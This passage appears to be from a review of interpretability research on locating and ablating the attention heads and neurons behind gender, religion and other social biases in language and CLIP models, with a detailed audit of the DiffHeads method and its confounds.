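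Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the head swaps in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* and found that the effect can be concentrated in a few heads. On WinoBias sentences, swapping the best single head in GPT-2 Small had an effect of 0.105, and adding heads one by one until 40% of them were swapped raised this only to 0.120. On WinoGender, a set of 44 sentences, the best head reached 0.019 and 40% of the heads reached 0.050, so the bias was less concentrated there.

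This conflicts with D'Souza's result less than it seems. An effect of 0.105 could mean that the ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.55. The model would then still prefer the stereotyped continuation, and its stereotype score (SS) might not change. Also, Yan and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the output, whereas D'Souza chose coordinates by their usefulness to a probe.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, extended the search to race and to other models, including BERT. They multiplied each head's output by a number set to 1, and calculated how fast a bias score would change if that number moved towards 0. The score compares how close a model's vectors for sentences about two groups are to its vectors for attributes, such as careers and family. They reported that a small set of heads contributed to the bias. But this gradient describes only the effect of a small change to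 a head's output, not its removal, and the score measures distances between vectors, not what a model writes.

### One influential head in CLIP

CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can label a photograph by comparing the image's vector with the text vectors of possible labels. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) tested a CLIP model whose image encoder has 384 heads on 25,416 photographs of people in 42 professions. The model labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors.

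To find heads that might cause such errors, they averaged each head's output over all images of a profession and compared the average with text vectors for the profession and for demographic groups. They selected four heads, all in the last three layers, and replaced each head's output with its mean over all images.

They measured bias with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the predicted profession depends on gender among people with the same true profession. Ablating the selected heads lowered V from 0.381 to 0.362, averaged over the professions with a significant gender difference. When they instead ablated four random heads from the same layers, V averaged 0.381 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The reduction was therefore specific to the selected heads, but it was only 5% of the bias.

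The effect was much larger for doctors. Ablating all four heads cut the gap between the shares of female and male doctors mislabelled as nurses from 38.8 to 18.6 percentage points. One head in the final layer accounted for most of this reduction. Ablating it alone raised the share of female doctors labelled correctly from 13.4% to 26.3%, while the share for men rose by about one point. However, ablating all four heads also lowered accuracy on nurses by 5.4 points. Yasser and colleagues therefore recommend using ablation to diagnose bias rather than to remove it.

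The selection procedure may have exaggerated the result. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of two selection thresholds and kept the one that lowered V most without lowering accuracy. They made this choice on the same images they used to report the result, so the small rise in overall accuracy, from 64.30% to 64.72%, is weak evidence that the ablation was harmless. Testing the heads on new images would help check this, although tuning alone is unlikely to explain such a large change from one head.

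The ablation also appears to have changed only each head's own term in the final sum, without rerunning later layers. If so, it measured direct effects, and compensation by later heads could not have reduced them.

The same method did not work for age. Ablating the three heads selected for age lowered V for age from 0.224 to 0.222, but lowered V for gender by 0.015, largely because the influential final-layer head was in both sets. The largest age gap in recognition was among guards, where the model recognised 89.3% of young people and 44.8% of older ones. The ablation slightly increased V for guards, though this is noisy with only 29 older guards. Yasser and colleagues leave open whether age bias is spread more widely or their ranking fails to find it.

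### A signal in the embeddings with a narrow exit

Even a signal that skip connections carry from the embeddings may depend on a few heads to reach the output. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) found this in models used for search, which turn a query and a document into vectors and score the match by their dot product. Chen and colleagues compared documents that differed only in gendered words, such as an article recommending nursing to "women", "men" or "you". Male versions tended to score higher than female ones, and neutral versions often scored higher than both.

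Chen and colleagues copied activations from one version into another, one position and layer at a time. Copying at the gendered word changed the score even before the first layer, so the difference was already present in the embeddings. This resembles D'Souza's proposal about stereotypes. But when they traced which heads passed the difference on to the final vector, only a few stood out. In the six-layer DistilBERT models, two heads in the last layer had the strongest effects, and three in the layer before had weaker ones. MiniLM was the only one of the five models tested in which the effect was spread over more heads.

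How a model forms its final vector helps explain this. Three of the models take this vector from the residual stream at a special token that represents the whole text. Only attention can carry the signal there from the gendered word, just as only attention can carry it from the group's name in GPT-2's fill-in sentences.

The other two models average the streams at all positions, so the gendered word's stream reaches the output without passing through any attention head. In the averaging model that Chen and colleagues describe in detail, the influence of this stream stayed roughly constant from layer to layer, as expected if skip connections preserved the signal. Late heads still contributed to the score difference, but ablating them cannot remove the part that bypasses attention.

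Replacing the late heads' outputs with their means reduced score differences, especially between male and female versions. It did not reduce the largest differences between gendered and neutral versions. In those cases, the neutral word often appeared in the query, as with "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?". The heads seem to carry information about matching words as well as gender, so removing them could make search results worse. Many late heads might affect the score, but Chen and colleagues do not report ablating random heads for comparison.

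The study also tested adding a vector for the difference between male and female versions. Adding or subtracting it at the embeddings reduced the score differences, perhaps because it acted as noise. Doing the same at the last-layer heads moved the model's preference in the chosen direction. The last-layer heads, where the signal leaves the network, may therefore be a better target than the embeddings, where it starts.

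### Choosing heads together

Testing heads one at a time can miss the most important ones. Suppose heads A and B carry the same signal, and the stereotyped word gains a lead of 1.0 as long as either head remains. Heads C and D add 0.2 and 0.1. Removing A or B alone changes nothing, so ranking the heads by their individual effects puts C and D first. Removing both C and D lowers the lead by 0.3, compared with 1.0 for removing both A and B.

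A greedy search, which adds the most useful head at each step, makes the same mistake. It picks C first and then D, because neither A nor B has any effect until the other is gone. Yan and colleagues measure this kind of interaction as

interaction = effect of both − effect of the first − effect of the second

For A and B, it is 1.0 − 0 − 0 = 1.0. They found that some pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small clearly interact.

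To choose components jointly, their method gives each one a dial, m, that runs from 0 (its normal activation) to 1 (its activation from the other sentence). All the dials start at 0.5, and gradient descent adjusts them together to increase the effect, subject to the penalty

λ₁ · (sum of m) + λ₂ · (sum of m(1 − m))

The first part keeps the number of selected components small. The second part is largest when m is 0.5, so it pushes each dial towards 0 or 1. A is already half replaced at the start, so replacing more of B can have an effect, and this lets the method find the pair.

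The table shows the effect of swapping 10% of the heads on WinoBias. A dash means the greedy search was too slow to run.

| Model | Best of 1,000 random sets | Ranked singly | Greedy | Chosen jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.080 | 0.108 | 0.111 | 0.109 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.190 | 0.374 | 0.391 | 0.381 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.221 | 0.523 | – | 0.546 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.322 | 0.279 | – | 0.752 |

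Choosing heads jointly rather than ranking them individually made little difference in GPT-2 but helped a lot in Llama, where the individually ranked heads did worse than the best random set. On WinoGender, however, individual ranking beat joint choice in Llama by 0.450 to 0.366.

A larger effect in this table doesn't necessarily mean a fairer model, because the method maximises the change in the ratio and does not stop when the two continuations are equally likely. When Yan and colleagues applied it to feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Medium, swapping at most 5% of the neurons gave an average effect of 68 million. A few prompts with tiny starting ratios could produce an average that large, much as near-zero denominators distorted D'Souza's first ranking.

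### Removing part of a head

A head can serve several functions, so removing only the part of its output related to bias might cause less damage than zeroing the whole head. To test this, Jahan ranked heads by how sensitive the model's loss on gendered sentences was to their attention weights, and compared two ways of modifying the top 20. In one, Jahan zeroed the heads. In the other, Jahan recorded how each head's output changed between "he" and "she", found the four directions that captured most of the change, and subtracted the output's projection onto them.

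Jahan measured bias on WinoBias as the average absolute difference between the probabilities of the original pronoun and its replacement, multiplied by 100. Lower values are better for both this gap and perplexity on ordinary text.

| Model | Gap: before | Heads zeroed | Four directions removed | Perplexity: before | Heads zeroed | Four directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 |
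| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 311.88 | 135.29 |

Removing four directions reduced the gap about as much as zeroing the heads did in three of the four models, and it raised perplexity much less. The two methods used slightly different head rankings, but the rankings shared at least 15 of their top 20 heads, so the type of ablation probably explains most of the difference. Part of the advantage may come from removing less from each head. Subtracting four random directions from the same heads would show how much.

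The gap is also a poor measure when an ablation damages the model. If "he" has a probability of 0.4 and "she" 0.2, the gap is 20 percentage points. If the ablation halves both probabilities, the gap falls to 10 points, although "he" is still twice as likely. This may explain some of the apparent success of zeroing.

Jahan used the same WinoBias data to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the result, and did not test random heads. Results on StereoSet, the second check, were inconsistent. In GPT-2, removing the four directions cut the WinoBias gap by 36% but raised the SS from 60.16 to 61.68. The heads and directions that influence pronouns may therefore be largely unrelated to the wider range of stereotypes in StereoSet.

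### Why removing more neurons can reverse the effect

A ranking can also fail by ignoring the direction in which a component pushes. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, looked for biased feed-forward neurons using pairs of prompts such as "The Christian was applying for the job" and "The Muslim was applying for the job". A neuron's score is

score = average over pairs of |mean activation on prompt 1 − mean activation on prompt 2|

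The absolute value makes the score unsigned. A neuron that strengthens a stereotype and one that weakens it can have the same score.

Suppose the three neurons ranked highest by one scoring rule contribute +3, −2 and −2 to a stereotyped answer's lead, and the rest of the model contributes +2, for a total of +1. Removing the first neuron reverses the bias, changing the lead to −2. Removing the second as well brings the lead to 0, and removing all three raises it to +2, twice the original.

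Martra and colleagues found a similar pattern on BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about short scenarios. In its ambiguous questions, the scenario does not contain the answer, while in the others it does. A positive score means that the model leans towards stereotyped answers. These are the scores for religion, in per cent:

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Ambiguous questions | Questions with enough information |
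|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

In the larger model, zeroing 20 of 229,376 neurons reversed the bias score on questions that gave enough information to answer. In the smaller one, zeroing five neurons reduced bias on ambiguous questions, but zeroing 40 increased it. Martra and colleagues attribute this to selecting a mix of neurons that push in opposite directions, and propose a signed score. They contrast their results with earlier work on BERT, which selected neurons that pushed towards the stereotype and consistently reduced the model's confidence in stereotyped completions.

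Opposing neurons are a plausible explanation, but Martra and colleagues did not measure the direction of each neuron's effect. They also did not zero random neurons for comparison, so some of the smaller changes could be noise. A high score may not mean that a neuron affects the answer. In the 1B model, the neuron with the highest score for religion scored 32% above the next, yet zeroing it moved the overall BBQ scores by at most 0.12 points. Martra and colleagues infer that the rest of the circuit compensated. A simpler possibility is that the neuron responds strongly to religious words but has little influence on the output. Choosing neurons with a probe has the same problem.

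General ability barely changed, with the 1B model keeping 99.49% of its original performance on average. This does not show that bias and ability use separate circuits, because zeroing a few random neurons might also do little harm.

### Stereotypes and facts about gender

A model needs some information about gender to use language correctly, such as that "she" is the expected pronoun for a woman or a sister. Assuming that a nurse is "she", however, is a stereotyped guess. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) introduces a benchmark that separates these cases and uses it to test whether researchers can remove the stereotypes while leaving the factual gender information intact.

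They first compared circuits, the sets of connections that reproduce most of a model's behaviour on a task. The circuits for stereotyped and factual gender overlapped heavily in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit for inferring gender from stereotyped descriptions fully reproduced the model's performance at inferring gender from pronouns.

They then zeroed the 50 feed-forward neurons that contributed most to stereotyped gender predictions. The table shows how the model divided its probability among the expected word, the word for the opposite gender and a neutral word such as "they" or "person".

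| Prompts | Expected word | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 67.66% → 47.03% | 28.90% → 23.81% | 3.43% → 29.16% |
| Factual | 91.49% → 79.86% | 7.17% → 12.38% | 1.33% → 7.77% |

The expected word lost more probability on stereotyped prompts than on factual ones, so the neurons were somewhat more important for stereotypes than for facts. But most of the probability lost on stereotyped prompts went to neutral words, not to the opposite gender. Judging by the averages, the expected word fell from 2.3 to 2.0 times as likely as its opposite on stereotyped prompts, and from 12.8 to 6.5 times as likely on factual ones. By that measure, the ablation weakened factual gender more. A shift from "she" to "they" for a nurse may still be welcome, but the model loses useful knowledge if it becomes less likely to use "she" for a sister.

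An ordinary bias benchmark could fail to detect this loss. On 104 gender items from StereoSet, the probability of the stereotyped completion fell from 65.26% to 62.60%. The drop was not statistically significant, but even a larger one would have looked like an improvement and shown no sign of damage to factual gender.

### Effect sizes and controls

These studies measure bias in different ways, so their percentages are not directly comparable. They do show that specificity and size are separate questions.

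| Study and model | What the ablation removed | Change in bias | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Souza, GPT-2 Small | About 400 coordinates of head outputs | 0.8% of the SS excess on fill-in sentences | No random control for the model |
| Yasser and colleagues, CLIP | 4 of 384 heads | 5% of Cramér's V for gender | No average change with random heads |
| Jahan, GPT-2 | 4 directions in each of 20 heads | 36% of the WinoBias gap | No random heads or directions |
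| Veloso and Schütze, Llama 3.1 8B | 50 neurons | 30% of the stereotyped word's probability | 13% loss on factual prompts |

The reduction in CLIP was more than nine times the standard deviation across random sets, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but about 95% of the measured bias remained. Even a small reduction can stand out clearly when random ablations hardly change the score. D'Souza's shift of 0.10 points might also stand out from random ablations. Jahan's reduction is much larger, but without a random control we can't tell how much of it depended on which heads were removed.

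The clearest effects of individual heads also concern gender, which English marks with a few very common words. D'Souza's SS combines four categories, so an effect limited to gender could be hard to see. A fairer test in GPT-2 Small would analyse each category separately. Researchers could use half of the StereoSet pairs to select heads by their effect on the log-probability gap, then ablate those heads on the other half and compare the result with that of ablating random heads from the same layers.

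## An audit of attention heads blamed for unfair answers

*Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) claims that a small group of attention heads drives unfair answers in chat models, and that switching those heads off roughly halves the rate of such answers. Alam repeated the procedure on two of the same models in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* and found no reduction. Most of the problems Alam's audit found with this reported success apply equally to a null result like D'Souza's.

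### DiffHeads

DiffHeads, a method by Han and colleagues, starts with questions that force a choice, such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. They collected 2,516 of these and asked each in two ways, once instructing the model to answer directly without reasoning and once instructing it to think step by step. A second language model then labelled every answer, counting a refusal to choose as fair and picking a group as unfair. Across eight models, the average unfairness rate was 51.8% for direct answers and 9.4% with reasoning.

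Han and colleagues suggest that certain heads produce bias when a model answers directly but are inactive when it reasons. Their method, DiffHeads, selects heads that contribute strongly to unfair answers but not to fair ones, then zeroes their outputs. These are the unfairness rates for direct answers, in per cent. In the two-turn version, the user names the trait first and the groups afterwards.

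| Model and dialogue | Original | Random heads zeroed | DiffHeads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one turn | 57.9 | 68.1 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, one turn | 31.7 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two turns | 47.5 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two turns | 83.1 | 85.3 | 53.6 |

The reductions are large, and zeroing random heads did not produce them. The claim that the method leaves general ability intact is weaker, because Llama's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.1% on a mathematics test and from 58.8% to 52.1% on a knowledge test.

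One of their experiments also fits the dormancy explanation poorly. In Qwen's last layer, zeroing the supposed bias heads changed the unfairness rate by up to 18 points for direct answers and by up to 60 points with reasoning. If the heads were dormant during reasoning, zeroing them should have had less effect with reasoning than on direct answers. Han and colleagues describe both changes as increases in unfairness, but removing the source of a bias should reduce unfairness.

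### How the heads are scored and selected

For each token in a response, let o be the vector that a head adds to the residual stream. Let v be a reference vector averaged over the response's opening tokens. The head's score is

S = average over response tokens of [max(0, o·v)]²

If the dot products on three tokens are 2, −1 and 1, the score is (4 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1.67. A high score means the head pushes the stream in the direction the response took. Alam points out that the score is partly circular, because the head helped produce the tokens from which v comes.

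Alam averaged the scores separately over fair and unfair responses, then standardised them within each layer. Without standardisation, later layers would dominate the ranking because the stream's vectors grow with depth. Alam then selected the heads that ranked in the top 20 for unfair responses but not for fair ones, which left ten in each model.

Alam chose some of these details because Han and colleagues do not state how many heads to take or which layer v comes from, and their equation for selecting heads does not match their description of it. Alam therefore ran the procedure twice, once with v from the final layer and once with v from the head's own layer. In Qwen, the two versions shared only two of their ten heads.

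Masking then set each selected head's output to zero at every token. In an early run, the masking code had silently stopped working, and the results looked just like a genuine null result. After that, Alam accepted a run only if masking had measurably changed both the model's next-token probabilities and its generated text.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) adds that the effect of zeroing depends on where it is done, because each attention layer mixes its heads' outputs before adding them to the stream. In GPT-2, zeroing a head's 64 numbers before this mixing removes the head. Zeroing 64 numbers afterwards removes a little of every head's output and leaves all the heads mostly working. D'Souza's scores shifted slightly, which shows that the ablation had at least some effect on the model.

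### Response length as an explanation

Alam's replication confirmed the behaviour that inspired DiffHeads. The unfairness rate fell from 80.0% for direct answers to 22.5% with reasoning in Qwen, and from 77.8% to 16.7% in Llama. The open question was whether the selected heads contributed to this difference.

One rival explanation was response length. A model can pick a group in a few words, but it usually explains a refusal. Among the Qwen responses used to select heads, unfair responses averaged 34.5 tokens and fair responses averaged 104.8, so a head that is simply more active in short responses would look like a bias head.

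As a check, Alam scored every head a second time, comparing long responses with short ones regardless of fairness. Across all heads, the two scores correlated at −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. Nine of the ten heads most associated with unfairness in Qwen were also among the ten whose activity dropped most in long responses. Four further checks gave consistent results.

All this evidence came from data in which unfair answers were nearly always short, so it could not show whether the heads tracked length or unfairness. Alam then separated the two by asking the same 60 questions with two new prompts, one for a choice with a detailed explanation and the other for a single short sentence. This produced long unfair answers and short fair ones. Alam kept the same ten heads, and the table shows how their score correlated with length and with the unfair label under each prompt.

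| Prompt | Correlation with length | Correlation with unfair label |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.679 | 0.780 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.224 | 0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | −0.277 | 0.387 |
| One short sentence | −0.025 | 0.725 |

When all four prompts were pooled, the score still had a correlation of −0.758 with length, but the relationship was inconsistent within single prompts. For one-sentence answers, length explained 1% of the variance in the score. Alam calls that result decisive, but these answers averaged ten tokens and rarely differed by more than a few, so length could explain little of the variance.

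The differences between prompts are stronger evidence. The one-sentence and reasoning prompts, with average responses of about 10 and 384 tokens, both raised the score, while the detailed prompt, at about 165 tokens, lowered it, so the score does not simply rise or fall with length.

Which prompt produced a response explained 64% of the variance, while length and the fairness label together explained 52%. Alam cannot tell which feature of the prompts was responsible, because their wording, layout and requested format all changed together.

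This is a problem for DiffHeads because it compares fair and unfair responses pooled from two prompts. Han and colleagues argue that the prompt wording cannot explain the differences they find, since every question appears in both styles. But the two styles are not evenly split between fair and unfair responses. In Alam's Qwen data, 48 of the 57 unfair responses came from the direct prompt, and 31 of the 43 fair ones came from the reasoning prompt. A head that merely responds to being told to think step by step would therefore score differently on the two groups.

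### Unfairness or a group's name?

Even under a single prompt, the selected heads scored higher on unfair responses. They might still be responding to something else that unfair responses share. Alam labelled a response unfair only if it named one of the two groups, so every unfair response contained a group word. Nearly all the fair one-sentence responses lacked one, because they tended to reject the trait, for example by denying that gender determines trustworthiness. The counts were as follows:

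| Label | Names a group | Names no group |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | 47 | 0 |
| Fair | 1 | 12 |

The phi coefficient measures the correlation between two yes-or-no properties, and reaches 1 when they always coincide. Here it is

φ = (47 × 12 − 0 × 1) / √(47 × 13 × 48 × 12) = 0.95

Only one of the 60 responses distinguishes unfairness from use of the word "men", so no statistical adjustment can establish which of the two a head tracks. The same doubt applies to D'Souza's probe, which may have learned which words tend to fill the blank in a stereotype.

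Alam measured this overlap only for one-sentence answers. Longer refusals have room to name both groups, so their overlap may be smaller. A better design would compare the probabilities of two fixed answers, such as "men" and "women", after the same prompt. Both answers name a group, so the presence of a group word could not explain a difference in their probabilities. Matched sentence pairs can still have the problem, because when only one word varies, that word nearly determines the label.

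### Zeroing the selected heads

Alam tested the selected heads on 80 new questions covering eight pairs of groups. The rates below leave out answers that took no recognisable position.

| Model and source of v | Unfair before | Unfair after | Became fair | Became unfair | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, final layer | 76.2% | 77.5% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen, head's own layer | 76.2% | 87.3% | 0 | 8 | 1 |
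| Llama, head's own layer | 70.8% | 79.5% | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Llama, final layer | 70.8% | 58.2% | not reported | not reported | 25 |

Alam excluded the last row because so many answers were unclassifiable. In each of the other three rows, more answers became unfair than became fair, so no selected set reduced unfairness in those tests. The change was statistically significant only in the second row.

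The heads did affect the models in other ways. On an earlier set of 100 questions, zeroing them in Qwen left every verdict unchanged but raised the average response length from 19.2 to 44.8 tokens. So a head can influence how a model answers without changing the choice that a bias score records.

Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. Removing the role-play instruction that came with the questions lowered Qwen's unfairness rate from 96.7% to 18.0%. With a neutral prompt, only 5 of the 60 selection questions produced an unfair answer, too few for DiffHeads to work with, so its findings in this setting come from a model that has been pushed into choosing.

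### How much do random heads change?

Alam built ten matched random control sets per model by replacing each selected head with a random one from the same layer. Alam then dropped any set that left more than a fifth of the answers unclassifiable, keeping nine for Qwen and eight for Llama.

With random heads zeroed, Qwen's unfairness rate ranged from 64.1% to 100%, and Llama's from 60.3% to 88.6%. Alam compared these ranges with the selected sets in the first and third rows of the table above, whose rates fell well inside them. Zeroing some random sets in Qwen reduced unfairness significantly, while zeroing others increased it.

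A single random set is therefore a poor control. Removing the selected heads would seem to reduce unfairness when compared with removing the random set that produced 100%, but to increase it when compared with removing the one that produced 64.1%. Han and colleagues give a margin of only about two points around most of their random results. If that margin reflects repeated tests of the same heads, the spread between sets could be much wider.

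Nine sets are still few. A common way to calculate a p-value from random controls is

p = (1 + number of random sets with at least as large an effect) / (1 + number of random sets)

With nine random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1, so even a selected set that beat all of them would miss the usual threshold of 0.05. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), a study of image-processing models, used 20 sets for most comparisons and 250 for two of them, where the smallest possible p-value is 0.004. It also drew some of its random heads from those whose attention to the image was similar to that of the selected heads. For bias, researchers could match heads by their attention to the group's name, to check that the selected heads do more than read that name.

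Selected heads can pass such a test. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, the five heads chosen on one part of the data had a larger average effect on the rest of the data than any of 1,000 matched sets of heads (p = 0.001). The study measured log-probability instead of counting flipped answers.

### Broken text that passes as fair

Ablation can also lower an unfairness rate by damaging the model. A garbled answer names no preferred group, so a scoring rule may treat it as a refusal. Alam found an example on the earlier set of 100 questions, after zeroing one set of random heads in Qwen:

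| Qwen | Unfair | Fair | Unclassifiable | Rate among classifiable answers | Rate if the rest count as fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 98 | 2 | 0 | 98.0% | 98% |
| Random heads zeroed | 80 | 2 | 18 | 97.6% | 80% |

Removing these random heads appears to reduce unfairness by 18 points if the unclassifiable answers count as fair, but the rate hardly changes if those answers are left out. The damage was visible in the text, where 34 of the 100 answers had faults such as doubled words ("the the"), compared with none before the removal.

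Excluding unclassifiable answers is safer, but it can still mislead. When Alam zeroed the heads selected with the final-layer reference in Llama, 25 of 80 answers became unclassifiable. Of the other 55, 32 were unfair, which gives the 58.2% in the earlier table. This was the only apparent improvement from any selected set.

Suppose the intact model gave 56 unfair answers and 24 fair ones, and the ablation garbled 24 of the unfair answers and one of the fair ones. That would leave 32 unfair and 23 fair answers, so the share of unfair answers would fall from 70% to 58.2% even though no answer had become fairer. Alam attributes the whole improvement to breakage, which is plausible, but some answers may have changed for the better.

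The judge that Han and colleagues used had to output either "Fair" or "Unfair", so it had no category for broken text. Some of their reported improvement could come from broken text that was labeled "Fair", although their random ablations mostly raised the rate of unfair answers.

*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) shows a way to check whether damage to the model distorts the results of an ablation. Ablating SAE features for storytelling made 12.7% of Gemma's outputs degenerate, compared with 6.7% for random features and 2.1% for the intact model. The study repeated its comparisons without any prompt that had produced a degenerate output, and the effects barely changed. In D'Souza's experiment, the language modelling score (LMS) partly serves as this check. It barely fell, so damage to the model is unlikely to have distorted the stereotype score much.

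### When does a null result count?

A null result is more convincing with a positive control, meaning the same test run on a case where an effect should appear. In Alam's audit, a comparison set of heads chosen by the same procedure did change the models' behaviour, so the test could detect effects.

The small number of test questions also cannot explain the lack of improvement. DiffHeads reduced Qwen's one-turn unfairness rate by 66%. A similar reduction on Alam's questions would have made about 40 of the 61 unfair answers fair, but the first selected set of heads changed only one.

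The selection of heads is harder to defend. Alam chose them using 60 questions, whereas the original study had 2,516. Rankings from separate halves of the responses agreed closely, so they were not just noise, but the 60 questions were all of one kind, and a larger, more varied set might have led to different heads. Alam also stored the models' weights in 4 bits each to save memory, without testing whether this affected the head scores.

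The labels add further uncertainty. Rules applied to the first 250 characters of each answer labeled it fair or unfair, and they agreed with the only human annotator on 86.7% of 120 answers. The original description of the procedure also leaves several choices open, so another reading of it could select heads that work. The audit is good evidence that this version of the procedure fails, but weaker evidence that Han and colleagues' result was wrong.

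The result is even weaker evidence about where bias is located. Zeroing the wrong ten heads would leave unfairness unchanged whether the bias came from ten other heads or from hundreds. Alam therefore does not conclude that heads play no part in bias. Earlier studies had changed bias by intervening on a few heads chosen for their effect on the output.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) found a similar failure in a model of gene activity. The study ranked 324 heads by how well their attention matched known cases of one gene regulating another. Zeroing the top 50 heads hurt the model less than zeroing 20 random ones. The model's score fell from 0.704 to 0.701 without the top heads, which was not a statistically significant change, and to 0.697 without the random ones, a small but significant drop.

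D'Souza's null result, which also lacks a positive control, may likewise mean that the probe pointed to the wrong places. Redundancy across the network would produce the same result, but the ablation alone gives no reason to prefer that explanation.
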